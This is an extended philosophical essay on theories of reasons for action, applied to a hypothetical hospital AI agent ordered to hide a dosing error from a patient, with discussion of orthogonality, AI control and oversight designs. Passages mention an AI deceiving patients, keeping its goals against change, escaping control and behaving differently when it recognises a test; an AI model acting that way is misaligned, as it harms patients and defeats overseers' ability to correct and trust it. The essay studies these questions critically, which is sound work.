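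The value theorist could also say that obedience is good because disobedience undermines a useful system of command. But a sailor who leaves his rain gear off may go unnoticed and undermine nothing, and a conscientious sailor would not think his reason to obey depends on whether anyone will notice. If the value theorist says instead that obeying is always good because it fulfils an obligation, Kiesewetter can repeat his argument about promises.

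Promises and commands may not persuade someone who doubts that people can create reasons by their say-so, so Kiesewetter adds an example about property. Aaron owns a bicycle, and Bruno is thinking of riding it without Aaron's consent. Even if the ride would do no harm and leaving the bicycle alone would do no good, Bruno has a reason not to ride it, because owning something includes a right that others not use it without permission. This reason does not depend on Aaron's choosing to refuse, since he may never have thought about it. If leaving the bicycle alone is good because it respects Aaron's right, its goodness depends on an obligation Bruno already has.

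Most people would say that it is up to Aaron who rides the bicycle, even if Bruno's riding it would make no difference to anyone, though a consequentialist may deny that Bruno would then have any reason to leave it alone. Similarly, the children can release their father from his promise, and the captain can withdraw her order. In each case, someone controls what another person is obligated to do, and Kiesewetter suggests that this is why the obligation does not depend on whether the action is worth doing.

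In his essay on egalitarian justice, Kiesewetter gives an example that does not involve property or normative powers in the same way. Tommy and Annika put equal effort into picking apples, and a juice-maker turns the apples into 100 bottles of juice. The juice-maker can give them 50 bottles each, or give 60 to one and 40 to the other. If every bottle would do either of them the same amount of good, both divisions would produce the same total benefit, but the juice-maker would still have a reason to give them equal shares.

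Kiesewetter thinks the reason to divide the bottles equally comes from Tommy's and Annika's claims to equal shares. A value theorist could say instead that it comes from equality being good in itself. But then, if the juice-maker's only alternative to an unequal division were to destroy all the bottles, there would be a reason to destroy them, because Tommy and Annika would be equal in having nothing. Kiesewetter thinks there would be no such reason. Some egalitarians accept that there would be one, though heavily outweighed, so this example will not persuade everyone.

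### Explaining the obligation by the value of having it

The father's reason to keep his promise to tie his right shoelace first might rest on the value of something other than the act itself. *Is There Value in Keeping a Promise?* (Molina, 2019) describes one such explanation, from David Hume and John Rawls. The practice of promising is valuable because it helps people to coordinate, and it survives only if enough people keep their promises. This explains why the practice should exist, but breaking one trivial promise will rarely damage it.

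Raz at first argued that people have reason to keep their promises because it is good that they can create special bonds with one another by binding themselves. Molina doubts this inference, because it can be good to be *able* to take on obligations even if there is nothing good about fulfilling each of them. Heuer tries to complete Raz's explanation by first saying what an obligation is.

Heuer follows Raz in treating an obligation as a protected reason, which is a reason to do something combined with a reason not to act on certain other reasons (an exclusionary reason). Suppose you have promised to have lunch with a friend, and a neighbour then invites you to brunch at the same time. The delicious food and the chance to get to know your neighbours are still reasons to go to the brunch, but you should not break your promise for them. If a child is drowning on your way to lunch, you should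 stop to help, because your promise does not exclude that reason. Obligations can therefore be binding without being especially weighty. They also don't require you to act from duty, so there is nothing wrong with keeping your promise because lunch will be fun.

Heuer discusses an objection from Ezequiel Monti. In Monti's example, David has promised to meet a friend for dinner but is exhausted after work, and his tiredness is an excluded reason. He stays at home because he believes, falsely and on poor evidence, that dangerous snow is coming. Since he has not acted on his tiredness, he seems to have done nothing that the exclusionary reason forbids, but he has still violated his obligation. Heuer answers that someone who knows which reasons are excluded, and makes no mistakes, has to decide on the basis of the others. Those reasons favour going to dinner, so David ought to go. His false belief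 about the snow may explain why he stayed at home, but it gives him no reason to stay.

Excluding reasons in this way is useful because it makes people more predictable. Your friend cannot easily tell how tired you will feel this evening, but she can plan around your promise if tiredness will not stop you from keeping it. Heuer thinks this helps explain why obligations are so important in social life.

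For promises, she adds a condition that Raz came to accept late in his career, that a promise creates an obligation only if the person who receives it has some interest in its being kept. His argument concerns cases that David Owens calls bare wronging, in which someone breaks a promise that nobody has any interest in his keeping. Raz thought any reason to keep such a promise would have no weight, because acting always takes at least a little time or energy, and that would always be enough to outweigh the reason. He concluded that there is no such reason.

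On this view, the father has a reason to keep his promise to tie his right shoelace first if the children care whether he does, but not if they are wholly indifferent. Heuer finds Raz's argument convincing, but it assumes that a promise gets its weight from the interests it serves. Owens thinks people have an interest in having authority over what others may do, and that promises serve this interest whatever they are about. He could say that the children's authority gives even a pointless promise some weight. Heuer objects that the children would have this authority whether or not their father kept his promise, so their authority does not explain why he should keep it. The objection is fair, but someone who thinks people should respect such authority for its own sake can deny that keeping the promise must serve any further interest.

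The promisee's interests alone cannot explain the obligation, because they may have given you a reason to act before you promised. According to Heuer, your promise keeps your own preferences from competing with those interests. The value of being able to bind yourself explains why a promise can create an obligation, and the promisee's interests explain how weighty that obligation is and which reasons it excludes.

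Heuer thinks this approach answers Kiesewetter. She treats ordinary reasons, which depend on the value of the action, as the central case and obligations as a variation that still depends on value, rather than looking for one formula that covers every reason. But she accepts that the value of the action does not explain the obligation on its own. Her account is therefore indirect, like Rowland's, and Kiesewetter says his argument concerns only direct theories.

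Kiesewetter also concedes that his argument will not persuade consequentialists who reject its moral premises. They can say that the father has no reason to tie his right shoelace first unless it will do some good. This is fairly easy to accept about shoelaces, but harder about using other people's property. Rowland thinks that, other things equal, a theory about the nature of reasons should not imply that a coherent and somewhat plausible moral view is false. This counts against the direct theory but does not refute it, since such a moral view may still be mistaken.

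If Kiesewetter is right, some reasons for action do not depend on the value of the action, but others still might. The value of the child's life may explain why you have a reason to wade into the pond, while the father's promise explains why he has a reason to tie his right shoelace first. Maguire's definition of a reason would still be false, because it has to cover every reason for action. Kiesewetter thinks the main alternative to this mixed view is a buck-passing account of value. He also suggests that someone who accepts the mixed view could look to correct reasoning for what all reasons have in common, as Setiya and Way do.

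## What an artificial agent ought to do on each account

Most of the agents discussed so far have been human. The exceptions, Thompson's Martians and McDowell's reasoning wolf, showed that on some accounts, what an agent has reason to do depends on what kind of creature it is. This matters in practice now that people give artificial agents work that can help or harm others.

Suppose a hospital uses an artificial agent to book appointments and write to patients. Because of a typing error in the pharmacy, a patient called Nora has taken ten times the right dose of a blood thinner. She feels well, but she could start bleeding and needs a blood test today. The hospital manager, who operates the agent, tells it to book the test, tell Nora it is routine and not mention the error. The agent could send that message, or it could tell Nora about the error. It could also book the test, refuse to call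 it routine, and ask Nora's doctor to explain what happened.

It is easy to confuse three questions about this case:

- Which reasons apply to the agent? Nora's danger may be a reason for the agent to tell her, or only a reason for some human being to tell her.
- Can the agent respond to reasons? It might send an honest message because Nora needs to know, or only because its training made messages of that kind more likely.
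- What should its makers build? They are human beings, so they have reasons whether or not the agent has any.

These questions can have different answers. A smoke alarm has no reason to wake anyone, but its makers ought to build one that works. The callous man at the pond may have a reason to save the child even though he cannot respond to that reason.

Graff, in *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), suggests that none of the main accounts of reasons gives a convincing answer to whether AI systems have moral reasons. Part of the difficulty is that the accounts rest on different assumptions about agents. Groff and Symons (2023) make the same point about ethical theories. A Kantian moral agent must be able to act on pure practical reason, while a moral agent on John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism must be able to calculate pleasures and perhaps to feel them.

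### Natural goodness and Thomism

For Foot and Thompson, reasons depend on what it is for members of a living kind to reason well. The hospital's agent is not alive, so we cannot appeal to how its kind lives to show that hiding the error is a defect of will. We can still judge it as an artefact, as Geach judged knives. A message that leaves Nora unaware of a danger makes it a bad agent of its kind if its purpose is to look after patients, but may make it a good one if its purpose is to protect the hospital from lawsuits. Since this standard takes the agent's purpose as given, we still have to ask whether that purpose is worth serving.

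Perhaps artificial agents could one day have a life form of their own, if they maintained and reproduced themselves. This would not help Nora, because their way of life might not include honesty towards human beings, just as a Martian's might not include rescuing human children.

Graff's own answer also appeals to ways of living, but it draws on Wittgenstein. Graff denies that today's AI systems, or any we can now foresee, have moral reasons, on the ground that such systems stand outside our "form of life". It seems that outsiders could partly join a form of life in this sense, and it is unclear how much of it they would have to share to have moral reasons. The hospital's agent takes part in some of the hospital's routines, but it cannot fall ill or depend on anyone's care.

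Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, argues from a Thomist position that an oak grows towards its own good because of what it is, whereas an AI system is an aggregate of parts with only "accidental unity" and gets its goals from its designers. He accepts that a machine could have virtues in a thin sense, as stable dispositions that make it do its work better. But he thinks virtue in the full sense requires an intuitive grasp of first principles, such as that good is to be pursued and evil avoided, and he holds that only something with an immaterial soul can have this. His argument therefore depends on Aquinas's view of the soul, which many philosophers reject, and not on how capable AI systems were when he wrote.

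Tabaczek allows for "machine" prudence. His example is a medical system that has data about a particular person and what flourishing would be for that person, and that makes sound judgements about treatment. If the hospital's agent were prudent in this way, it would judge that Nora should know about the error. But strictly speaking, the precepts of natural law would bind the manager and the makers, not the agent. A manager who uses it to deceive Nora does wrong much as he would by forging a letter from her doctor. This account seems right when the manager orders the deception. It is less helpful if the agent starts hiding errors without instruction, because there may then be no human who chose to deceive anyone.

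### Value, basic reasons and ideal deliberation

The answer is most direct on the value-based theory. Maguire defines a reason in terms of what an action would promote, whatever kind of thing performs it. If Nora knows about the overdose, she is more likely to notice the first signs of bleeding and get help. That is good, so there is a reason to tell her.

The agent can also use the theory to compare its options. Suppose a serious bleed has a value of −1,000, and Nora's chance of one is 5 per cent if she thinks the test is routine and 1 per cent if she knows the truth. The reason to make sure she knows then has a weight of (0.05 − 0.01) × 1,000 = 40. If an automatic message would cause her distress valued at −5, but hearing the news from her doctor would cause distress valued at only −1, the agent has most reason to ask the doctor to tell her, provided the doctor can do so in time.

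Suppose instead that the overdose was harmless and that Nora would gain nothing from knowing about it. Many people would say that the hospital should still tell her, because she has a right to know what it has done to her. A value theorist can say that respecting her right is good. But Kiesewetter's argument about Aaron's bicycle then applies, since respecting the right seems to be good only because there is already an obligation to respect it. (The manager's order does not cancel this obligation, because a manager's authority over staff does not extend to having them deceive patients.)

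The value-based theory still rests on the assumption that the agent acts, because otherwise a smoke alarm would have a reason to ring. If we add Raz's condition that a fact is a reason for someone only if it could guide them, we cannot say which reasons the hospital's agent has until we know whether it can respond to reasons at all.

If reasons are basic, Nora's danger simply counts in favour of telling her. But as Dancy pointed out, a reason is always a reason for someone. Her danger is obviously a reason for her doctor and not for a thermostat, but if nothing more basic explains why a fact is a reason, it is hard to say whether the hospital's agent is more like the doctor or the thermostat. A defender can reply that reasons apply only to something that can make judgements about reasons. Even if the agent is only the manager's tool, Scanlon's theory of what we owe to each other still explains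 why the manager is wrong to give the order, since patients could reasonably reject any principle that lets hospitals hide dangerous errors from them.

On Williams's view, the agent's reasons depend on its motives. It may have a reason to tell Nora if its training has given it something like concern for patients, but if it has been trained to care only about filling appointments and following instructions, it may have none, however well it deliberates. Its makers could therefore remove its reasons for honesty by training that concern away. People who find it hard to believe that the callous man has no reason to save the child will find this at least as hard to accept.

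Smith's earlier view avoids this result only if all fully rational agents, including artificial ones, would want the same things. It also assumes there is a fact about what this particular agent would want if it were fully informed and rational. With a human, we imagine the same person with fewer false beliefs and more coherent desires. But developers might make an artificial agent better informed and more coherent by training it further, and different training might give it different desires. It is then unclear which resulting system is the ideal version of the agent that has to write to Nora.

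### Constitutivism and whether the machine is an agent

Constitutivists have to assume more about the machine, because they hold that some norms bind every agent just because it is an agent. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency and autonomy, partly because they work within the rigid limits of pre-programmed objectives. If so, these norms give the hospital's agent no reasons. But "pre-programmed" describes timetable software better than it describes a language model. Developers train a language model on examples and feedback rather than writing out its dispositions one by one, and its behaviour sometimes surprises them. People also get many of their goals from their upbringing, so it would take a further argument to show that goals that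 come from training cannot be the system's own.

A system might also be able to follow Kantian reasoning without being a Kantian agent. In the University of Kansas's *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, the philosopher Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu accepts that AI has no practical judgement, but thinks that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, do an equivalent job that can allow a system to form maxims. The hospital's agent might then consider the maxim "I will call a test routine whenever my operator prefers it" and reject it, though on Sanwoolu's view this would not make it a moral agent.

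Suppose the hospital's agent is an agent after all. Korsgaard would say that its reasons express its practical identity. If that identity is "the manager's loyal assistant", the agent may have a reason to hide the error, unless it must also value something it shares with Nora. Korsgaard's argument appeals to our humanity, so to extend it to the machine she would have to say that what matters about humanity is the capacity to reflect, and that the machine has this capacity too.

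Smith's later argument gives a clearer result. His ideal agent wants not to interfere with other agents as they learn about the world and pursue what they want. Telling Nora that the test is routine interferes with both, so the agent has a reason not to say it. Even constitutivists who derive only requirements of non-interference can therefore condemn the lie. It is less clear that they can explain why the agent should tell Nora about the error if she never asks.

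Enoch's shmagent is also less fanciful here, because engineers might build something that plans and acts much as an agent does without aiming to constitute itself. Ferrero could say that such a system cannot raise a real objection to the norms of agency, but the system could still deceive Nora.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

What an artificial agent ought to do may differ from what even an intelligent one would do. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a reason not to rely on some people's hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see what is good and pursue it. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. On this view, an extremely intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a particular island or making as many paperclips as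 possible.

The thesis is weaker than it may sound, because Bostrom limits it in several ways:

- By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
- "More or less" leaves room for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a machine that could change itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.
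- "In principle" means that such combinations are possible. It does not mean that they are equally likely, or that it would be easy to give a machine whatever goal we choose.
- The thesis is about intelligence and not about rationality. Parfit thought it irrational not to care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no side on this, but points out that someone with this attitude could still be excellent at planning.

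Bostrom notes that his orthogonality thesis would be supported by Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone, but he does not rely on that view. The thesis could hold even if there were objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, because a machine could be a superb planner and still lack the ability to understand them.

A value theorist can accept all this, because what Bostrom calls intelligence is close to the cleverness that Aristotle thought a bad man could have.

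The thesis is compatible with the guise of the good, which concerns what *seems* good to the agent. It is hard to see what an agent could find good about an endless supply of paperclips, but a machine to which paperclips seemed worth having for their own sake would still be acting under the guise of the good. Its mistake would not make it any worse at planning.

Anscombe would ask the machine what is good about paperclips. If it answered that nothing is good about them and it just wants them, it would be like the man who wants a saucer of mud, and she would deny that we can understand it as wanting them. Bostrom can accept this, because he allows for powerful "optimization processes" with nothing like human beliefs or desires. Quinn's radio man might become very skilled at finding silent radios without seeing any point in turning them on. If the guise of the good is true, it may affect whether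 we should say that the machine *wants* paperclips or acts intentionally, but it doesn't affect how many paperclips the machine makes.

Bond finds a stronger claim in Anscombe, that what the agent sees as good must really be one of the many forms of good. This claim rules out intentionally pursuing paperclips for their own sake. But even if it is true, an agent could still deceive Nora for the sake of a hospital's good reputation, because that reputation is worth having.

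### Whether intelligence would correct a bad goal

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values, arguing that evolved intelligence is value-laden because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible about organisms, and Bostrom expects evolved aliens to care about things like food, injury and their offspring. But his thesis is about which agents are possible, and engineers need not produce an artificial agent the way evolution produced animals. The argument would refute him only if intelligence were impossible without an evolutionary history.

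Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but object to its use in the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. That argument has two premises: AI may become superintelligent and escape our control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think "intelligence" in the first premise means general intelligence, like ours but greater, while in the second it means only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find efficient ways of reaching a given goal.

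Müller and Cannon argue that no single meaning of "intelligence" makes both premises true. Human beings sometimes reflect on their goals and give them up, so someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this is pointless. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine with greater general intelligence could not do the same. If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises, they doubt the first, because a program that plays chess better than any human being has no information about the world beyond the board. They still accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could cause great damage.

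Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that enough instrumental intelligence is what a machine would need to maximise paperclip production, since instrumental intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Such a machine would probably reflect on its instrumental goals, such as whether to build another factory first. But Müller and Cannon's argument requires it to reflect on its *final* goals, and Häggström thinks it highly uncertain that it would do so in ordinary circumstances. Bostrom suggests that it might not because a machine is less likely to achieve its present goals if it later stops having them, which gives it an instrumental reason to keep them.

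Müller and Cannon may well be right that a general intelligence could reflect on its final goals, but reflection would not necessarily improve them. Gibbard's Caligula could reflect at length and still want people to suffer. If there is value to discover, a reflective machine might discover it, but it would have to be able to recognise value and be moved by what it recognised. Skill at planning may not be enough for either.

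Wright and Sparks (2023) argue in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* that designers should aim for that ability. They start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism of giving machines fixed objectives. Like King Midas, we may get exactly what we asked for and regret it. Russell proposes machines that try to find out what people want and remain uncertain about it, so that they always have some incentive to ask us and to let us switch them off.

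Wright and Sparks see this as progress but point out that people can want bad things. If the hospital's agent asks the manager what he wants, he will say he wants Nora not to find out. They argue that machines should respond to normative reasons for adopting ends, and that a machine that doesn't do what there is good reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine". They do not claim that machines could have autonomy in Kant's sense.

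This does not contradict Bostrom, since they use "intelligent" for something more demanding than skill at planning. A machine that efficiently deceives patients is equally dangerous whether or not we call it intelligent. But their proposal gives designers a different aim from Russell's. The hospital's agent would have to be uncertain whether what the manager wants is good, as well as uncertain what he wants. It would then have a reason to consult Nora's doctor even after the manager had made his wishes perfectly clear.

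### Whether a machine can respond to reasons

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues against a common doubt about machines, which is that they may be unable to respond to reasons because they may not be conscious. Acting for reasons requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and Semler argues that these often have no particular feel. A traveller can believe that Switzerland is a country, and bring her passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. Semler argues that moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding do not require consciousness either. A critic could reply that the traveller and the teacher are conscious beings, and that states without any feel might count as beliefs and desires only in a mind that has some conscious states.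 But the examples do shift the burden of proof to the critic, who now has to explain what consciousness adds.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, raises a different objection, about how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings as a single score, and the first model learns to give answers that score highly. Sarma's argument runs roughly as follows:

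1. To be governed by a norm, a system must treat some limits as ones it may not cross, and not as costs to be weighed against benefits.
2. It must also be able to stop when it detects that it is about to cross such a limit, even if carrying on has the highest expected value.
3. Training of this kind puts accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else on one scale, and the system's outputs come entirely from maximising on that scale.
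4. So the system cannot meet either condition. A huge penalty for lying would not help, because avoiding a penalty is still maximising.

The third premise is doubtful because it rests on an inference from how training works to how the trained system works. Training adjusts a model to raise its score, but the finished model need not calculate that score when it answers a question. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, yet it produced people who keep promises that leave them worse off, without thinking about their descendants. Sarma says that each phase of training narrows what the system can do in ways that cannot be undone when people use it, but stopping might be one of the things the system has learned to do.

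The first premise also fits only some reasons. Most reasons can be outweighed, as Nora's distress can be by her need to know. Sarma's description is closer to Raz's exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other considerations. But Sarma is right that an honest message does not show that a system is governed by a norm of honesty. As Sarma points out, a recording and a witness can both accurately show that the defendant was at the scene, but only the witness is obliged to tell the truth.

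Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that current language models already respond to reasons in a weak sense. A system is weakly responsive if, in at least one other situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. Developers ask models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. A model that has to comment on a friend's mediocre novel cannot apply a fixed rule, so it has to judge what honesty and kindness require in that case. Sekatskaya adds that if a system can respond to other people's reasons, nothing seems to prevent it from responding to its own.

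This sets a low standard. The hospital's agent would meet that standard if it would have warned Nora before she took a second overdose, even if it would hide errors in every less dramatic case. A system can also track what people want without treating anything as a reason, as a con artist's software might. So Sekatskaya's argument makes it plausible that language models adjust to what people count as reasons, but it doesn't settle whether the models themselves treat these things as reasons.

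The evidence about how well they do this is mixed. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2025) tested whether models reason logically about what people must and may do. Even the best models it tested were often inconsistent in basic inferences, such as the step from "you must" to "you may". As with people, the subject matter of an argument also affected how they judged its logic. Newer models may do better, and people who make such mistakes still respond to reasons.

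*Artificial Persons* (2026) is more favourable. It credits the leading language models with considerable normative competence because they can apply general commitments coherently to particular situations and govern their behaviour by long, complex constitutional documents. Its main argument does not require any present system to have a full moral capacity of the kind John Rawls described.

We could test the hospital's agent by running the case many times and changing one fact each time, so that the dose was harmless, the doctor has already told Nora, or the manager will never read the message. If what the agent says depends on Nora's danger and what she already knows, but not on whether the manager will read it, that is evidence that the agent responds to the right facts. *Artificial Persons* warns that a sophisticated system may recognise a test and behave differently in it. But it also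 suggests that if we can tell when a system is *not* acting from a given reason, we can tell when it is. That seems too optimistic, because one bad result can rule out an explanation, but even many good results may fit several explanations.

Some philosophers would say that no such test could be enough, because having commitments is a social achievement rather than a capacity inside the system. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a view on which commitments and entitlements depend on people holding one another to account. Nora can demand an explanation from the manager, but the agent has nothing to lose if she blames it. This may show that the agent cannot take responsibility for the message, but it does not show that the agent has no reasons. A castaway whom nobody will ever hold to account still has a reason to pull a drowning child out of the sea.

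### What its makers ought to build

The makers can leave many of these questions open, because Nora's danger is a reason for *them* to build an agent that does not deceive her. Graff thinks systems without moral reasons might still be "functionally moral", meaning they respond to the morally important features of a situation. He doubts we can trust them to do so across a wide range of situations, because they lack the uncodified skill of seeing which features matter. But he thinks such systems may be feasible in limited domains, and hospital scheduling could be one.

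The best action for the agent may differ from the behaviour it is best to build into it. An agent that sometimes misreads records and tells patients about errors it thinks it has found will frighten some people about errors that never happened. The makers may do better to build one that refuses to send false messages and passes suspected errors to a doctor. Smith's ideal adviser similarly takes the squash player's anger into account.

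Many designers use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of a situation, an action and the resulting situation. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask what this number could represent. It might represent a reason for or against the action, but there are usually several reasons on each side, and they are of different kinds, such as harms and promises, not just quantities to add up. It might instead represent how good the action is in some respect, but a single number allows for only one respect, whereas going for a run is good for your health and bad in that it is uncomfortable.

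Suppose an agent's message to Nora earns 6 for warning her and −2 for frightening her. The agent receives a total of 4, and it might receive the same for a cheerful reminder that frightens nobody. Even if the totals rank messages correctly, they do not show that the first message left something to apologise for. In Knoks and Slavkovik's example, you break a promise to have dinner with a friend because you stop to save a drowning child. The promise is outweighed, but it still explains why you feel you should apologise.

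A designer could reply that the reward can be a sum of several parts, each of which keeps its label. The labels would help explain what the agent did, and Maguire could accept this reply. It would not satisfy Raz, because a single total cannot represent a choice like the one between nursing and the cello.

Knoks and Slavkovik prefer a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which gives the agent a separate reward for each value. The agent first does as well as it can by the most important value, then by the next, and so on. This makes room for different reasons, but the order of importance never changes. If honesty always comes before avoiding distress, the agent will tell Nora about a trivial error during her panic attack. Most philosophers think the relative importance of such considerations depends on the circumstances. Saving a child's life matters more than keeping a promise to meet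 for dinner, but keeping that promise may matter more than giving a child a small treat.

They also object to designs that mix moral and other rewards. One team trained a system to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts by combining a policy for scoring points with another learned from demonstrations of the desired behaviour. But the rewards behind the second policy also included some for eating dots, so they were not a separate moral standard.

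Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, call this sort of mixing the "flattening problem". Most AI agents have a single policy that combines pursuing the task with respecting moral limits, so nobody can see or challenge how it settles conflicts between them. GRACE, which they designed to contain AI agents of almost any kind, divides the work among three parts:

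- A moral module works out from explicit reasons which types of action are permissible.
- A decision-making module contains the original agent and chooses the most effective action of a permissible type.
- A guard checks the chosen action and blocks it if it is not of a permissible type.

In the hospital case, the moral module might infer that Nora has had a dangerous overdose, and that this requires the agent to make sure someone tells her. The decision-making module would then find the earliest time when her doctor is free. If that module still produced a message describing the test as routine, the guard would block it.

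The moral module learns from a "moral advisor", which could be a person, a committee or a set of principles the public has agreed on. When the agent does something wrong, the advisor tells it what it should have done and why. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an AI therapist that has to protect a patient's confidences but also recognise when a risk of self-harm requires it to tell someone. They mention two early implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but leave systematic testing for later.

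GRACE makes reasons explicit but doesn't specify what makes them reasons. That suits someone who takes reasons as basic, but a value theorist or a Thomist could also act as the moral advisor. The advisor has the final say, which creates a difficulty. If the hospital gives that role to the manager, the moral module will learn that a risk of lawsuits is a reason for silence. The design would still help, because an inspector could find that reason in the system and object to it. Another difficulty is deciding what counts as an action of a given type. "Your doctor would like to check your medication" contains no falsehood, but it may not count as telling Nora about the error. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that such questions can be hard and may raise philosophical problems about action.

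Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, proposes a more radical change than GRACE, which still contains an agent that pursues goals. Grietzer argues that rational people do not have final goals and that rational AI systems should not have them either. People act rationally when their actions fit into practices such as mathematics, friendship or art. A mathematician tries to do excellent mathematics rather than produce as many theorems as possible, and her excellent work tends to lead to more, by herself and by others. Grietzer's formula is "promote x x-ingly", so someone who cares about kindness promotes kindness kindly.

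This is close to Aristotle's view that living well consists in acting well. Grietzer thinks it also has safety advantages. An agent whose goal is to maximise mathematical results might take over the planet to get more computers. An agent devoted to mathematics as a practice plausibly would not, because that is not part of doing mathematics well. Grietzer admits, though, that the boundaries of a practice are not always clear. Some practices support people in other practices, as a couples' therapist supports a relationship without being part of it. Scheduling could support medical care in this way. The hospital's agent would then refuse to deceive Nora because deceiving patients is not a way of caring for them, without first having to calculate whether the deception did more harm than good.

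Grietzer recognises that an agent devoted to supporting one practice might harm people outside it, and thinks that virtues such as kindness should therefore apply to everything an agent does. But practices can also be bad in themselves. By Grietzer's definition, a practice needs actions that score highly by its standards and tend to lead to more such actions. Covering up errors in a hospital could meet that condition, because it could have its own standards of skill and each successful cover-up could make the next one easier. To explain why the agent should help care for patients rather than cover up errors, we have to say that caring for patients is worth doing.
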